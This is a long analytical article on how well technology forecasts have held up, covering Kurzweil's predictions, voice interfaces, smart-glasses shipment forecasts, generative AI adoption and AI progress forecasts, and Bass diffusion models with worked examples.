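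Kurzweil (2010) graded his own 147 predictions for 2009 in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. He rated 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct" (likely to come true within a year or two), 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. By his count, 86 percent were correct or essentially correct.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to do the same job. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements, and nine volunteers made 531 judgments on a five-point scale. The judgments split roughly evenly between right and wrong. The volunteers differed from Kurzweil mainly in how they read his words. They were no stricter about dates, since Armstrong had given the predictions until 2011 to come true. A commenter on the companion post, also titled *Assessing Kurzweil*, noted that "X is Y" can mean that X is always Y, usually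 Y, or Y at least once.

Kurzweil's defense of his eyeglass prediction depends on that ambiguity. When a critic called it false, Kurzweil replied that he never said such displays would be the majority "or even common". Some military units used them, and companies such as Brother and NEC were producing them in Japan. On that reading, the prediction was true. Armstrong told volunteers to ask whether someone in 1999 could have profited from believing a prediction. Anyone who invested based on this one would probably have lost money, because seven years after the target date makers were still shipping only about 160,000 AR headsets a year, according to IDC.

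Kurzweil also read some of his other predictions generously. He had predicted that clothing and jewelry would commonly contain personal computers, and he marked this correct, citing phones in shirt pockets, iPods worn on sleeves and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. Most readers in 1999 would not have pictured a jacket with a computer in its pocket. He was right that most portable computers would lack keyboards, but their owners mostly type on a touchscreen instead of speaking.

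Kurzweil also supplies the best evidence against the dictation forecast. He notes that in November 2009 some observers still thought phones were a long way from recognizing continuous speech from any speaker. A month later a dictation app was the most popular free program on the iPhone. The technology arrived almost exactly on time, but people could hardly have been dictating most of their text that same year, and they still type most of it.

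Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. The results were much worse. The volunteers judged about half the statements flatly false and only about a quarter true or mostly true. They all agreed on only five statements, which they judged false. These were about virtual presence and touch, including a prediction that phone calls would routinely use three-dimensional images projected to the eye.

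The prediction that most interaction would be through gestures and speech is harder to judge. It was at least partly right if swiping a screen counts as a gesture, but wrong if a gesture means moving a hand through the air, as a reader in 1999 might have assumed. The prediction that glasses and contact lenses would be the main interface was clearly wrong, since makers shipped fewer than 6 million headsets of all kinds in 2019 and people did most of their computing on phones.

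Kurzweil's method should have worked best for computing power, because he extends curves of how much computation a dollar buys. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares his prediction of 20 million billion calculations a second from a machine costing about $6,000 with an Apple desktop that managed 11 trillion and cost more than $10,000. The blog calls this a shortfall of about 1,000 times, but its figures work out to about 1,800. Part of the gap may come from the choice of machine, since a desktop is not the cheapest way to buy raw computation, but no other choice would close most of it.

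Kurzweil argues that a delay of a few years shouldn't matter much. He has bet that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person in conversation. If one passes in 2033, he would lose the bet but would still consider his vision essentially correct, because his critics were expecting it to take centuries. That is a reasonable reply to those critics, but it is hard to reconcile with his reason for making predictions, which was that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* adds that Singularity University, which he co-founded, charged $15,000 for a nine-day executive course, and that his enterprises depend on the credibility of his vision.

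### Gates and Abrash

Some technologists have made narrower predictions over about five years. In February 2008 Bill Gates told students at Carnegie Mellon University that Microsoft expected people to do more internet searches by speaking than by typing within five years. In 2016, three years after that deadline, only 20 percent of Google searches on phones in the United States were spoken, although phones are where speaking is easiest. Unless the share had fallen since 2013, which nobody has suggested, Gates's prediction was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. In 2014 Ng made much the same prediction for Baidu, with a deadline of 2019.

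Michael Abrash, chief scientist of the headset maker Oculus, predicted in October 2016 that by 2021 VR headsets would have about 4,000 by 4,000 pixels per eye and a 140-degree field of view. The best-selling headset of 2021, the Quest 2, had 1,832 by 1,920 pixels per eye, so the predicted pixel count was about 4.5 times too high. That comparison is a little harsh because Abrash had expensive equipment in mind, but even Apple's $3,499 Vision Pro, released three years after the target date, had only about 11.5 million pixels per eye, compared with the 16 million he predicted. His prediction is unusually easy to check, but it concerns only what engineers can build, so it could have been right even if nobody wanted the headset.

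### A bet on talking to machines

The most careful attempt to fix the terms of a prediction in advance was a bet between the AI researchers Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty. *AI Magazine* published it in 2019 in *The Future of Voice Interfaces to Intelligent Assistants*, part of a column that encouraged researchers to turn loose claims about AI into bets that others could judge. Aroyo held that by 2025 it would be realistic for people to talk to assistants as in *Her*, a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with the voice of his computer's operating system, and Welty disagreed.

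The bettors chose to track minutes of speech per device, and asked whether the number would grow linearly, by the same amount each year, or faster, by more each year. Suppose people spoke to each device for two minutes a day in 2019 and three in 2020. By 2025, use would reach eight minutes a day if it kept rising by one minute a year, or about 23 if it kept rising by 50 percent a year. The two paths are hard to tell apart early on, at 4 and 4.5 minutes in 2021, so the bet needed measurements over several years.

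Aroyo and Welty could not find the data. Amazon, Google and Apple could presumably have calculated it from their own records, but had no reason to publish a number that might show how little people talked to their products. Neither side appears to have announced a winner since the end of 2025.

The measure also had weaknesses that better data would not have fixed. Because it is an average per device, it can fall when people buy more devices, even if they talk more in total. Someone who talks to one speaker for ten minutes a day, then buys a second and talks for 14 minutes in total, drops from ten minutes per device to seven. Many owners already had more than one speaker by 2018, so this could have affected the average. The measure also counts a long run of kitchen timers the same as a conversation of equal length, although the film is entirely about conversation.

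Speaking is faster than typing, which is a good reason to expect people to talk to their devices more. *Smartphone speech recognition can write text messages three times faster*, from Stanford News, describes an experiment in which 32 people aged 19 to 32 entered about 100 everyday phrases into a phone by speaking and by typing. Half worked in English and half in Mandarin, and speech was about three times faster. The participants had grown up texting, so the comparison didn't favor speech.

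But the experiment gave people the words, and someone writing a real message also has to think of what to say. If a 20-word message takes 15 seconds to think of, ten to speak and 30 to type, speaking cuts the total from 45 seconds to 25, which makes it 1.8 times as fast as typing rather than three times. Spoken replies are also slower, because most people read faster than they listen. And on a train or in a shared office, many people would rather not talk aloud to a machine, however accurate its speech recognition is.

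Aroyo would have a strong claim to have won if the bet had been about capability alone. In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a ChatGPT voice that could laugh, change its tone and cope with interruptions, and Sam Altman posted the single word "her". Welty has the better case on how people use computers. Andrew Ng, one of the most persistent advocates of speech, wrote in *Building Voice-Enabled Apps is Easier Than You May Think* that people still control most desktop and web applications with a keyboard and mouse. Ng now hopes that people will also talk to many applications, which is far more modest than expecting speech to take over.

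Other technologists still date their predictions without saying what would count as success. Battelle Media's *Finally, Voice Interfaces For The Home* is the sixth item in a list of predictions for 2026. Its author's family bought four smart speakers about ten years ago and came to "kind of hate them" because they failed on questions such as what time the Giants were playing. Alexa+ and Gemini can probably answer such questions now. Whether the prediction has come true depends on whether it was about the quality of the answers or the number of people using voice interfaces.

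### Why the function looks right

These technologists were often right about what people would want a computer to do, but usually wrong about the date and the device. Part of their success in predicting functions comes from how people score predictions. Once a car can warn its driver about traffic, the prediction that it would do so counts as correct from then on, whereas a predicted date is wrong for good once it is missed. A function described loosely enough will also match some product eventually, so the number of correct predictions grows with time even if the forecaster had no special insight. Armstrong's volunteers rated the prediction that an underclass would still exist as the most accurate of Kurzweil's 105 statements about 2019.

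The forecasts about devices were wrong because maps, dictation, video calls and messages all ended up on the phone. Adding an app to something people already carry takes little money or effort, while a new device has to be worth buying, charging and carrying. Weiser and Kurzweil expected many computers spread around a room or a person's body. The ISTAG experts came closer, since Maria's wrist device was an extension of the mobile phone, but they expected it to borrow screens and computing power from its surroundings. Snap is now betting that people want an alternative to the phone. According to ZURB's *Voice AI*, the company planned to begin selling its Specs display glasses on 16 September 2026 for $2,195, after more than ten years of development. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told investors that the glasses were for a future in which people "spend less time operating screens".

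Some of Kurzweil's readers think he is right about what will happen but wrong about when. If his predictions come true ten years late, glasses should become the main interface by 2029. If they take twice as long as he expects, it should happen by 2039. Makers sell roughly 1.2 billion smartphones a year, and IDC expects shipments of 3 million display glasses in 2026. To match phones, shipments of display glasses would have to grow about sevenfold every year until 2029, or 59 percent a year until 2039. Meeting the 2039 date would mean sustaining for 13 years the growth rate that IDC wrongly expected headsets to sustain for four.

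## Forecasts that were too low

Most of the forecasts scored so far were too high, one of them by a factor of more than 100. But in the same years forecasters largely overlooked wireless earbuds and smart glasses without displays, and since early 2025 they have mostly been too cautious about AI software. Dividing every forecast about new technology by some large number would therefore make some of them worse.

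### Glasses without a display

IDC counted 2.7 million smart glasses without displays shipped in 2024. Its totals for 2025 imply about 9.1 million, more than three times as many. It counted about 2.25 million in the first three months of 2026.

There are few forecasts of this growth to check, because IDC's long-range forecasts from 2022 and 2023 covered only headsets and display glasses. In September 2024, 11 months after the Ray-Ban Meta glasses went on sale, IDC was still predicting that headsets would drive strong growth through 2028.

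In Meta's *First Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg said he used to think AR glasses would not become mainstream until they had full holographic displays, but he now saw "a meaningful market for fashionable AI glasses without a display". In their prepared remarks, neither he nor the finance chief, Susan Li, forecast how many pairs Meta would sell, and Li credited the hardware division's 30 percent revenue growth to Quest headsets. Many styles of the glasses had sold out, so Meta had evidently made too few of those styles, though the size of the shortfall can't be determined without its production plan.

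EssilorLuxottica reported in mid-2025 that revenue from the glasses had more than tripled in a year, according to Fortune (2025). By then Zuckerberg was predicting that smart glasses would be the main way people use AI, but he gave no date.

Display glasses had received most of the attention but remained a small part of the market. Omdia counted 730,000 AI glasses with displays shipped in 2025, or 8.4 percent of all AI glasses, according to BizTechReports. Meta's display model accounted for 84,000 of them. That figure understates demand for the model, which exceeded supply, but Meta shipped almost 90 times as many glasses in total.

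Once analysts began forecasting display-less glasses, their short-term forecasts did well. In September, IDC (2025) forecast that shipments would grow 247.5 percent that year, which implies 9.4 million shipments and an error ratio of about 1.03. Omdia forecast in the same month that 10 million AI glasses would ship in 2026. But makers shipped 8.7 million in 2025, according to TelecomLead's *AI Glass Market Reaches 8.7 mn in 2025 as Meta Leads Market*, so Omdia's forecast implied growth of only 15 percent in 2026.

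### The slower spring of 2026

Shipments of display-less glasses grew 167 percent from a year earlier in the first quarter of 2026 and 54 percent in the second. The growth rate fell partly because shipments in the second quarter of 2025 were already much higher than in the first. But the absolute increase also shrank, from about 1.4 million pairs in the first quarter to about 0.9 million in the second.

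China's smart eyewear market shrank for the first time, by 8 percent, according to TechNode. Shipments of display-less glasses there fell 35.4 percent to 332,000, while shipments of headsets and display glasses together grew 85.8 percent to 279,000. Shipments in the comparison quarter were probably unusually high, because Xiaomi launched its AI glasses on 26 June 2025, four days before that quarter ended, and probably filled shops with them. Still, TelecomLead had called mainland China the fastest-growing market for AI glasses in 2025, and few of its readers would have expected shipments to fall by a third.

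Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026 look like those of a different industry:

| What the firm counted | Growth, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Counterpoint: AI glasses, with or without displays | 263% |
| Counterpoint: AI glasses without displays | 258% |
| Counterpoint: all smart glasses | 212% |
| IDC: all glasses without displays | about 93% |
| IDC: all glasses and headsets | 70.5% |

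Some of the difference comes from definitions. Counterpoint Research's *Global Smart Glasses Shipments Grew 139% YoY in H2 2025* (2026) separates AI glasses, which sold for about $360 on average, from basic audio glasses, which sold for about $63. Demand for basic audio glasses was weakening, so excluding them raises the growth rate. Including them lowers Counterpoint's figure to 212 percent, according to its *Global Smart Glasses Ecosystem and Market Trends* (2026). TMTPost reports that IDC's category covers both audio glasses and those with cameras, so 212 percent is the fairer comparison with IDC's 93 percent.

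The rest of the gap comes from the first half of 2026. In both firms' figures, makers shipped a little over two and a half times as many glasses in the second half of 2025 as in the first. Counterpoint then shows shipments rising another 22 percent in the first half of 2026, while IDC's figures imply a fall of more than a quarter. Applied to IDC's total for the second half of 2025, those two changes would give results more than 3 million pairs apart.

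IDC is probably closer. A fall after the holiday season is normal for gadgets, and Omdia's figures also imply a fall of at least a third.

### Forecasts for 2026 that are still open

With less than a month of 2026 left, several forecasts depend on a holiday quarter that nobody has counted yet.

Android Authority's *Meta beware* (2026) reports that the research firm Smart Analytics Global expected Google's forthcoming Android XR glasses to sell nearly 2 million units in 2026, and shipments of all smart glasses to reach up to 15 million. Meta took until the end of 2024 to sell its first 2 million pairs, and Google would have to match that within months. The article also puts Google's share at about a fifth of all units sold, but 2 million is only 13 percent of 15 million, so at least one of these numbers must refer to something else.

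| Forecast for 2026 | Made | First half | Needed in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC: 13.6 million display-less glasses | June 2026 | 4.7 million | 8.9 million, about a third more than in late 2025 |
| Omdia: 10 million AI glasses | September 2025 | 4.2 million | 5.8 million, fewer than in late 2025 |
| Omdia: over 15 million AI glasses | March 2026 | 4.2 million | Nearly 11 million, up to 60 percent more than in late 2025 |
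| Smart Analytics Global: nearly 2 million Android XR glasses | 2026, before launch | None | Nearly all of it |

Omdia's older forecast will be too low unless shipments fall below last year's. Growth would have to speed up again for shipments to reach its newer forecast. Omdia also expected 1.2 million AI glasses to ship in China in 2026, up from nearly 1 million in 2025, but that now looks harder to reach after the weak second quarter.

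Ubrani and Llamas forecast in March that display glasses would pass VR and mixed-reality headsets in volume by 2027. Makers shipped 505,000 display glasses and 548,000 headsets in the second quarter of 2026, so this could happen a year early. The fall in headset shipments would be a major reason.

IDC still expects display glasses to grow much faster than display-less glasses up to 2030, at 41.9 percent a year against 18.9 percent, partly because display glasses start from a lower base. Even so, it forecasts that makers will ship 27.3 million display-less glasses in 2030, more than twice the 12.2 million with displays.

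### IDTechEx checks its own forecast

Market research firms rarely revisit their old forecasts publicly. *What did the past 10-years teach us about Wearables?* (Hayward, 2021) is an exception, comparing the British firm IDTechEx's 2016 forecast for wearable devices with its 2021 data. Hayward, the firm's principal analyst, writes that firms avoid such comparisons partly because product definitions keep changing. IDTechEx tracked 35 types of wearable in 2016 and 55 in 2021.

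The largest underestimate was for "hearables", electronic devices worn in the ear. When IDTechEx made its forecast in the second quarter of 2016, the word was new and applied to a few startups and prototypes, so the firm included only basic figures for headphones and hearing aids. Apple launched AirPods at the end of that year. Other companies followed, and by 2021 wireless earbuds dominated the headphone market.

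IDTechEx did better on smartwatches. Its unit forecast held up reasonably well, but it expected prices to fall as they had for fitness trackers, and they stayed high. IDC now also expects prices to fall for display-less glasses. If they don't, and IDC is right about units, revenue in 2030 would be about $10 billion, not $6 billion.

Hayward drew four lessons:

- A launch by one of the largest companies can change a market more than almost anything else. Apple took 36 percent of all wearables revenue, mostly through the Apple Watch and AirPods.
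- The smartphone stays at the center for longer than forecasters expect. IDTechEx had several times predicted a shift away from it, and each time was far too early. Hayward now expected that shift to take decades.
- Technologies improve at different speeds. Earbuds benefited from a large industry already working on low-power radio, whereas AR and VR still faced hard problems in optics and displays after far more investment.
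- Forecasters need to be clear about what they have left out, because a product they treated as too small to track can become the main story.

Hayward traces every major error in the 2016 forecast to underestimating one of these points. The first point has since had a mixed record. Hayward wrote that if Apple or a similar company entered AR and VR within two to five years, it could transform the industry very quickly. Apple began selling the Vision Pro a little over two years later, but headset shipments fell again in 2025. Meta and EssilorLuxottica, also large companies, did transform their market, so a company's size seems to help only when the product is good.

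The fourth lesson held up better, and the article itself is an example. Hayward listed over-the-counter hearing aids, AR and VR headsets, electronic skin patches and smart clothing as areas where growth might suddenly jump in the next two to five years, but did not include glasses without a display.

Hayward judged the forecasts generously, concluding that the numbers were far from perfect but that the "stories" about how each sector would grow had held firm and the errors tended to balance out across the industry. Such stories are easier to get right than numbers, as Kurzweil's scorecards also showed, and an accurate industry total would have been little help to a headphone maker that relied on the 2016 forecast.

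### How quickly people took up generative AI

ChatGPT reached 1 million users in five days after its release in late 2022, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. AI Frontier, a collection of adoption statistics, lists 730 days for Twitter and 1,277 for Netflix. The comparison slightly favors ChatGPT, because Netflix charged its customers while ChatGPT required only a free account. But ChatGPT kept growing, and by February 2026 it had 900 million weekly users, about 50 million of whom paid.

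*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reports a series of nationally representative surveys of Americans aged 18 to 64 about their use of generative AI at work and at home. It measures each technology's spread from its first mass-market product, which for the personal computer was the IBM PC of 1981. The first survey found that 39.4 percent used generative AI less than two years after ChatGPT's release, as VentureBeat reported in *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds*. PCs took three years to reach 20 percent.

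People took up generative AI at work about as fast as they had taken up the PC, and overall use spread faster than either the PC or the internet. A 2022 forecast based on the PC would therefore have been about right for use at work and too low for use outside it. The Decoder points out that PCs and internet connections cost more and needed more equipment. That is a fair objection to treating the speed of adoption as a sign of how much people value AI, and also a good reason to have expected AI to spread faster.

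The exact levels are less certain. One version of the paper puts the share of people using generative AI in late 2024 at 45 percent, while a draft by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) puts it at nearly 40 percent. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports 54.6 percent for August 2025, up ten points in a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* gives 62 percent for May 2026. Careless answers distort these figures less than they distorted surveys of voice shopping, because far more people use generative AI than shopped by voice.

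Different surveys can still give very different numbers for the same month. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, compares three of them from the end of 2025:

| Question | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Workers employed at firms that use AI | 78% |

All three can be true. About 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the largest 0.9 percent employ more than half of all workers and are the most likely to use AI. The wording of the survey question also affects the results. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking whether they used it in any business function. After the change, the share of manufacturers saying yes rose by 159 percent.

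The Census survey also contains an accurate forecast. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June the actual share was in line with that. These firms had a much easier task than OC&C's survey respondents had with voice shopping, because they were predicting their own use of a familiar kind of software over a short period.

Most people use generative AI lightly. In November 2025, 12 percent of workers had used it on the job every day in the previous week, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that only a quarter of users use it daily. St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that at least a fifth of workers used AI in more than 80 percent of occupations, but that at least half of workers used it in fewer than 3 percent of job tasks. A 2022 forecast that most adults would try generative AI by 2026 would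 have been right, but a forecast that most workers would rely on it every day would have been far too high.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Fast adoption shows that forecasts were too low only if someone forecast slower adoption. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) collected such forecasts and scored them in October 2026. Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI was a real possibility by 2030, and was accused of believing the companies' publicity. Some of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel that asks experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of forecasting geopolitical events) the same questions.

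| Measure | Forecast | Outcome | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | 0.34 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | 0.43 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | 0.7 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | 0.9 |
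| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company (the scenario *AI 2027*) | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion | 0.6 |

For forecasts whose deadline hasn't arrived, the final ratio will be about the same or lower unless revenue or scores fall. The forecasts of test scores missed by the most, although Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel. The forecasts about work and money were also too low, but all by less than a factor of two.

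Forecasters did worst on mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

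According to Todd, superforecasters and the public were the most pessimistic, and AI experts also expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about politics and war, where predicting little change is usually right, and that habit may have hurt them here. Todd blames his own errors on a different habit. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also read test scores on the wrong scale. In the early stages a score tends to multiply, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent suggests that 10 percent may soon become 20.

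Todd's review included his own forecasts and covered 18 months that began just as progress accelerated, so a calmer period might have given a different result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* provides a partial check because it scores a survey whose questions were fixed in advance. Half of the survey's 421 participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. On five tests of AI ability, the geometric mean of the participants' error ratios was about 0.92. Their forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, at 40 percent against an actual 40.7.

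The same people forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, so the ratio of forecast to outcome was 0.53. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error, because many assumed revenue would grow two- or threefold in a year, which gives at most $19 billion even from the correct starting point. Revenue grew 4.8-fold. By contrast, IDC's headset analysts repeatedly corrected their starting figure but kept a growth rate that was far too high.

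AI optimists did not underestimate everything. Epoch AI's respondents expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6 percent did. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may also prove too high. Todd correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

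### What the underestimated products had in common

ChatGPT was free, ran on phones and computers that people already owned, and was useful within a minute of opening it. Earbuds and display-less glasses share some of these advantages, since they connect to a phone and improve something people already wore. The glasses also work as sunglasses, headphones and a camera even if the owner never speaks to the assistant, so buyers did not have to rely on the AI being good.

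Price matters less than it seems. Demand for basic audio glasses at $63 weakened while sales of AI glasses at $360 rose sharply, and smartwatches sold well without getting cheaper. The extra cost beyond what a buyer would have spent anyway may be a more useful measure. Someone who needs new glasses or sunglasses pays at most a few hundred dollars extra for a smart pair, whereas a mixed-reality headset costs $742 on average and replaces no other purchase.

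Other products had the same advantages and still fell short of forecasts. Screenless VR viewers were cheap and worked with phones people already had, but the market for them collapsed. Voice shopping cost nothing extra and ran on speakers in tens of millions of homes. Few people found a reason to keep using either. Lasting usefulness is therefore the most important of the three traits and the hardest to judge before a product goes on sale.

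Within six months of launch, many styles of Meta's glasses had sold out, and customers were returning more Humane AI Pins than they were buying. An analyst who watched for such signs in 2024 could have raised the forecast for the glasses and cut the one for the pin well before the annual totals came in.

IDTechEx made its forecast before AirPods existed, so watching early buyers would not have helped with earbuds. The only protection against this kind of error is to leave room in a forecast for products that nobody sells yet. That can make an industry total more accurate, but it doesn't help a manufacturer decide what to build.

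## Diffusion models and studies of forecast accuracy

A forecaster with three years of sales figures for a new device still has to guess how many people will eventually buy it. Marketing researchers have worked on this problem since the 1960s, mostly with diffusion models, which are equations that describe how a product spreads through a population. Other researchers have checked hundreds of past technology forecasts to find out which methods worked best.

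### How the Bass model works

The best-known diffusion model assumes that the timing of people's first purchase depends on how many others have already bought. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, explained this as a mixture of innovation and imitation. The model has three parameters:

- *m* is the ceiling, the share of the population that will ever buy the product.
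- *p* measures outside influence, such as advertising and news coverage, which works from the first day.
- *q* measures imitation, the influence of people who already own the product.

Let F(t) be the fraction of eventual buyers who have bought within *t* years of launch. At any moment, those who have not yet bought are doing so at a yearly rate of p + qF. If *p* is 0.03 and *q* is 0.7, the rate at launch is 3 percent a year, because nobody owns the product yet and F is 0. Once half of the eventual buyers own it, the rate is 0.03 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 38 percent a year. Sales rise as owners multiply, then fall as fewer and fewer people are left to buy. Solving for F gives:

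F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

Here *e* is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Multiplying F(t) by *m* gives the share of the whole population that owns the product after *t* years. Plotted over time, this share forms an S-shaped curve.

Bass tested the model on 11 consumer durables (long-lasting household goods), and it predicted the size and date of their sales peaks well. Mahajan, Muller and Bass (1995), in *Diffusion of New Products*, describe the same pattern across many products and countries. But most of these curves were fitted to past sales. A good fit to a full sales history confirms the S shape, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the curve in the third year of sales.

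The model also covers only first purchases, so it is better suited to forecasting ownership than shipments or active use. A buyer's second speaker, for example, adds to shipments but not to F.

### Two products with the same start

Suppose two companies each launch a smart speaker. The first speaker will never reach more than 35 percent of people, and the second will eventually reach 75 percent, but the first spreads faster among the people it appeals to.

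| Share of people who own one | Ceiling 35% (p = 0.06, q = 0.9) | Ceiling 75% (p = 0.03, q = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Year 2 | 9.3% | 9.0% |
| Year 3 | 17.9% | 18.4% |
| Year 4 | 25.9% | 31.4% |
| Year 5 | 30.9% | 45.5% |
| Year 7 | 34.3% | 65.3% |

For the first product in year seven, (p+q)t is 0.96 × 7 = 6.72, and e^(−6.72) is about 0.0012. F is therefore 0.9988 ÷ (1 + 15 × 0.0012), or 0.981. 98.1 percent of 35 is 34.3. For the second product, (p+q)t is 5.11, F is 0.871, and 87.1 percent of 75 is 65.3.

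During the first three years the two products stay within half a point of each other, a gap too small for a survey with a two-point margin of error to detect. By year seven the second has almost twice as many owners. OC&C forecast that 55 percent of American homes would have a smart speaker, which is halfway between the two ceilings. Early growth like this could not have shown whether that forecast was too high or too low.

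The two products diverge in year four, when the number of new owners starts to fall for the first but keeps rising for the second. In the Bass model with values like these, sales peak shortly before half of the eventual buyers have bought, so the data contain little information about the ceiling until about that point. Extending the recent growth rate does not solve this, because the first product gains 92 percent more new owners in year two than in year one and 40 percent more again in year three, but 7 percent fewer in year four. IDC's forecasts of headset shipments for 2021 assumed average growth of more than 50 percent a year throughout the forecast period, so they did not allow for a peak.

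### Estimates from short series

Forecasters use a computer to find the values of *p*, *q* and *m* that best fit the sales so far. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) examined how those estimates changed for 12 innovations with each added year of data. For each 10 percent increase in the number of adopters observed, the estimated ceiling rose by roughly 5 percent and *q* fell by 10 percent. Studies of this kind had often put the ceiling close to the number of people who had already bought.

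The estimates can drift even if the Bass model is right for those products. Van den Bulte and Lilien simulated sales that followed the model exactly, apart from random noise, and the estimates still drifted by about the same amount. Under conditions typical of marketing data, the method could put the ceiling 20 percent too low and *q* 30 percent too high. The bias depended on how noisy the data were, how many years they covered and how far the product still was from its ceiling. Adding parameters to the model made the drift larger for the six innovations on which the two researchers tried it.

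Smart speakers show how far off a Bass forecast based on a few early data points can be. Edison Research found that 7 percent of Americans owned one in 2017, 18 percent in 2018 and 23 percent in 2019. A Bass curve fitted to those three figures, starting in early 2015, soon after Amazon introduced the Echo, has a ceiling of about 24 percent. Ownership passed that level in 2020 and reached 39 percent in 2026. The fitted *q* of about 1.9 was a warning sign, since the average in published studies is 0.38. The fit is also sensitive to small changes in the data. Changing the 2018 figure to 16 percent and the 2019 figure to 25 percent, two points each, raises the ceiling to about 33 percent.

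The bias can also run the other way. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The impact of heterogeneity and ill-conditioning on diffusion model parameter estimates*, used simulations and 12 real data sets to show that its direction depends on the shape of the adoption curve. When a product has a longer tail of late buyers than the Bass model allows for, the estimated ceiling starts too high and falls as more data arrive. Forecasters cannot know how long the tail will be while the product is new.

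Still, forecasters who fitted a Bass curve to early headset sales would probably have avoided IDC's mistakes. Shipments were shrinking in 2017, so the curve would most likely have predicted few buyers beyond the existing owners. IDC's growth rates look much more like assumptions about future products than a curve fitted to past sales.

### Before take-off

Tellis, Golder and Foster (2012) point out in *Predicting Sales Takeoff for Whirlpool's New Personal Valet* that researchers have typically fitted diffusion models to sales from around the time of take-off, when slow early sales turn into rapid growth. The models therefore leave out the earlier period, when forecasters know least, and assume that the product succeeds. Most of the devices sold by Humane, Rabbit and the makers of AR headsets never reached take-off.

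*Will It Ever Fly?* (Golder and Tellis, 1997) was the first paper to study take-off directly. Golder and Tellis found that sales of new household products typically rose by more than 400 percent at take-off, while managers tended to forecast steady, linear growth. To identify the year of take-off, they compared each year's percentage growth in sales with a threshold. The threshold was lower for products that already sold more, because a product that sells only a thousand units can triple its sales without taking off. This rule identified the correct year for more than 90 percent of their product categories.

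Sixteen categories introduced after the Second World War took off an average of six years after launch, when the price had fallen to 63 percent of its original level and 1.7 percent of households owned the product. Categories introduced before the war had taken 18 years. Golder and Tellis built a hazard model, which estimates the chance each year that a product will take off if it has not already done so, mainly from its price, its year of introduction and the share of households that own it. The model's predictions of the take-off year were wrong by an average of 1.9 years when made at launch and 1.2 years when made one year ahead. It is therefore more useful for deciding whether to keep supporting a product than for deciding how many units to make for the next Christmas season.

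Smart speakers took off sooner than average, since 7 percent of Americans owned one just over two years after the Echo appeared. Sales of glasses without a display also grew quickly, with Meta selling 2 million pairs worldwide by the end of 2024 and more than 7 million in 2025. Even if each of the first 2 million pairs had gone to a different American home, only about 1.5 percent of homes would have had one, so the jump came at or below the average ownership level that Golder and Tellis found.

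Display glasses do not fit the averages. Google began shipping Google Glass to developers in 2013, so the six-year average would have put take-off in 2019. In 2021, makers shipped only about 285,000 AR headsets. If Glass is treated as an experiment, the six years could start with a later product, but forecasters who choose the launch date afterwards can make almost any take-off appear to fit the average.

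The averages also cover only products that took off, so they can't be used to estimate a new product's chance of doing so. Price is a weak predictor of takeoff. Humane cut the price of its AI Pin to 71 percent of the original within six months of launch, and shut the product down four months later. Golder and Tellis noticed that many products took off near $1,000, $500 or $100, in the prices of the time. A product that cost $500 in 1980 would cost about $2,000 today, so the current average price of a little over $500 for display glasses doesn't indicate that they are about to take off.

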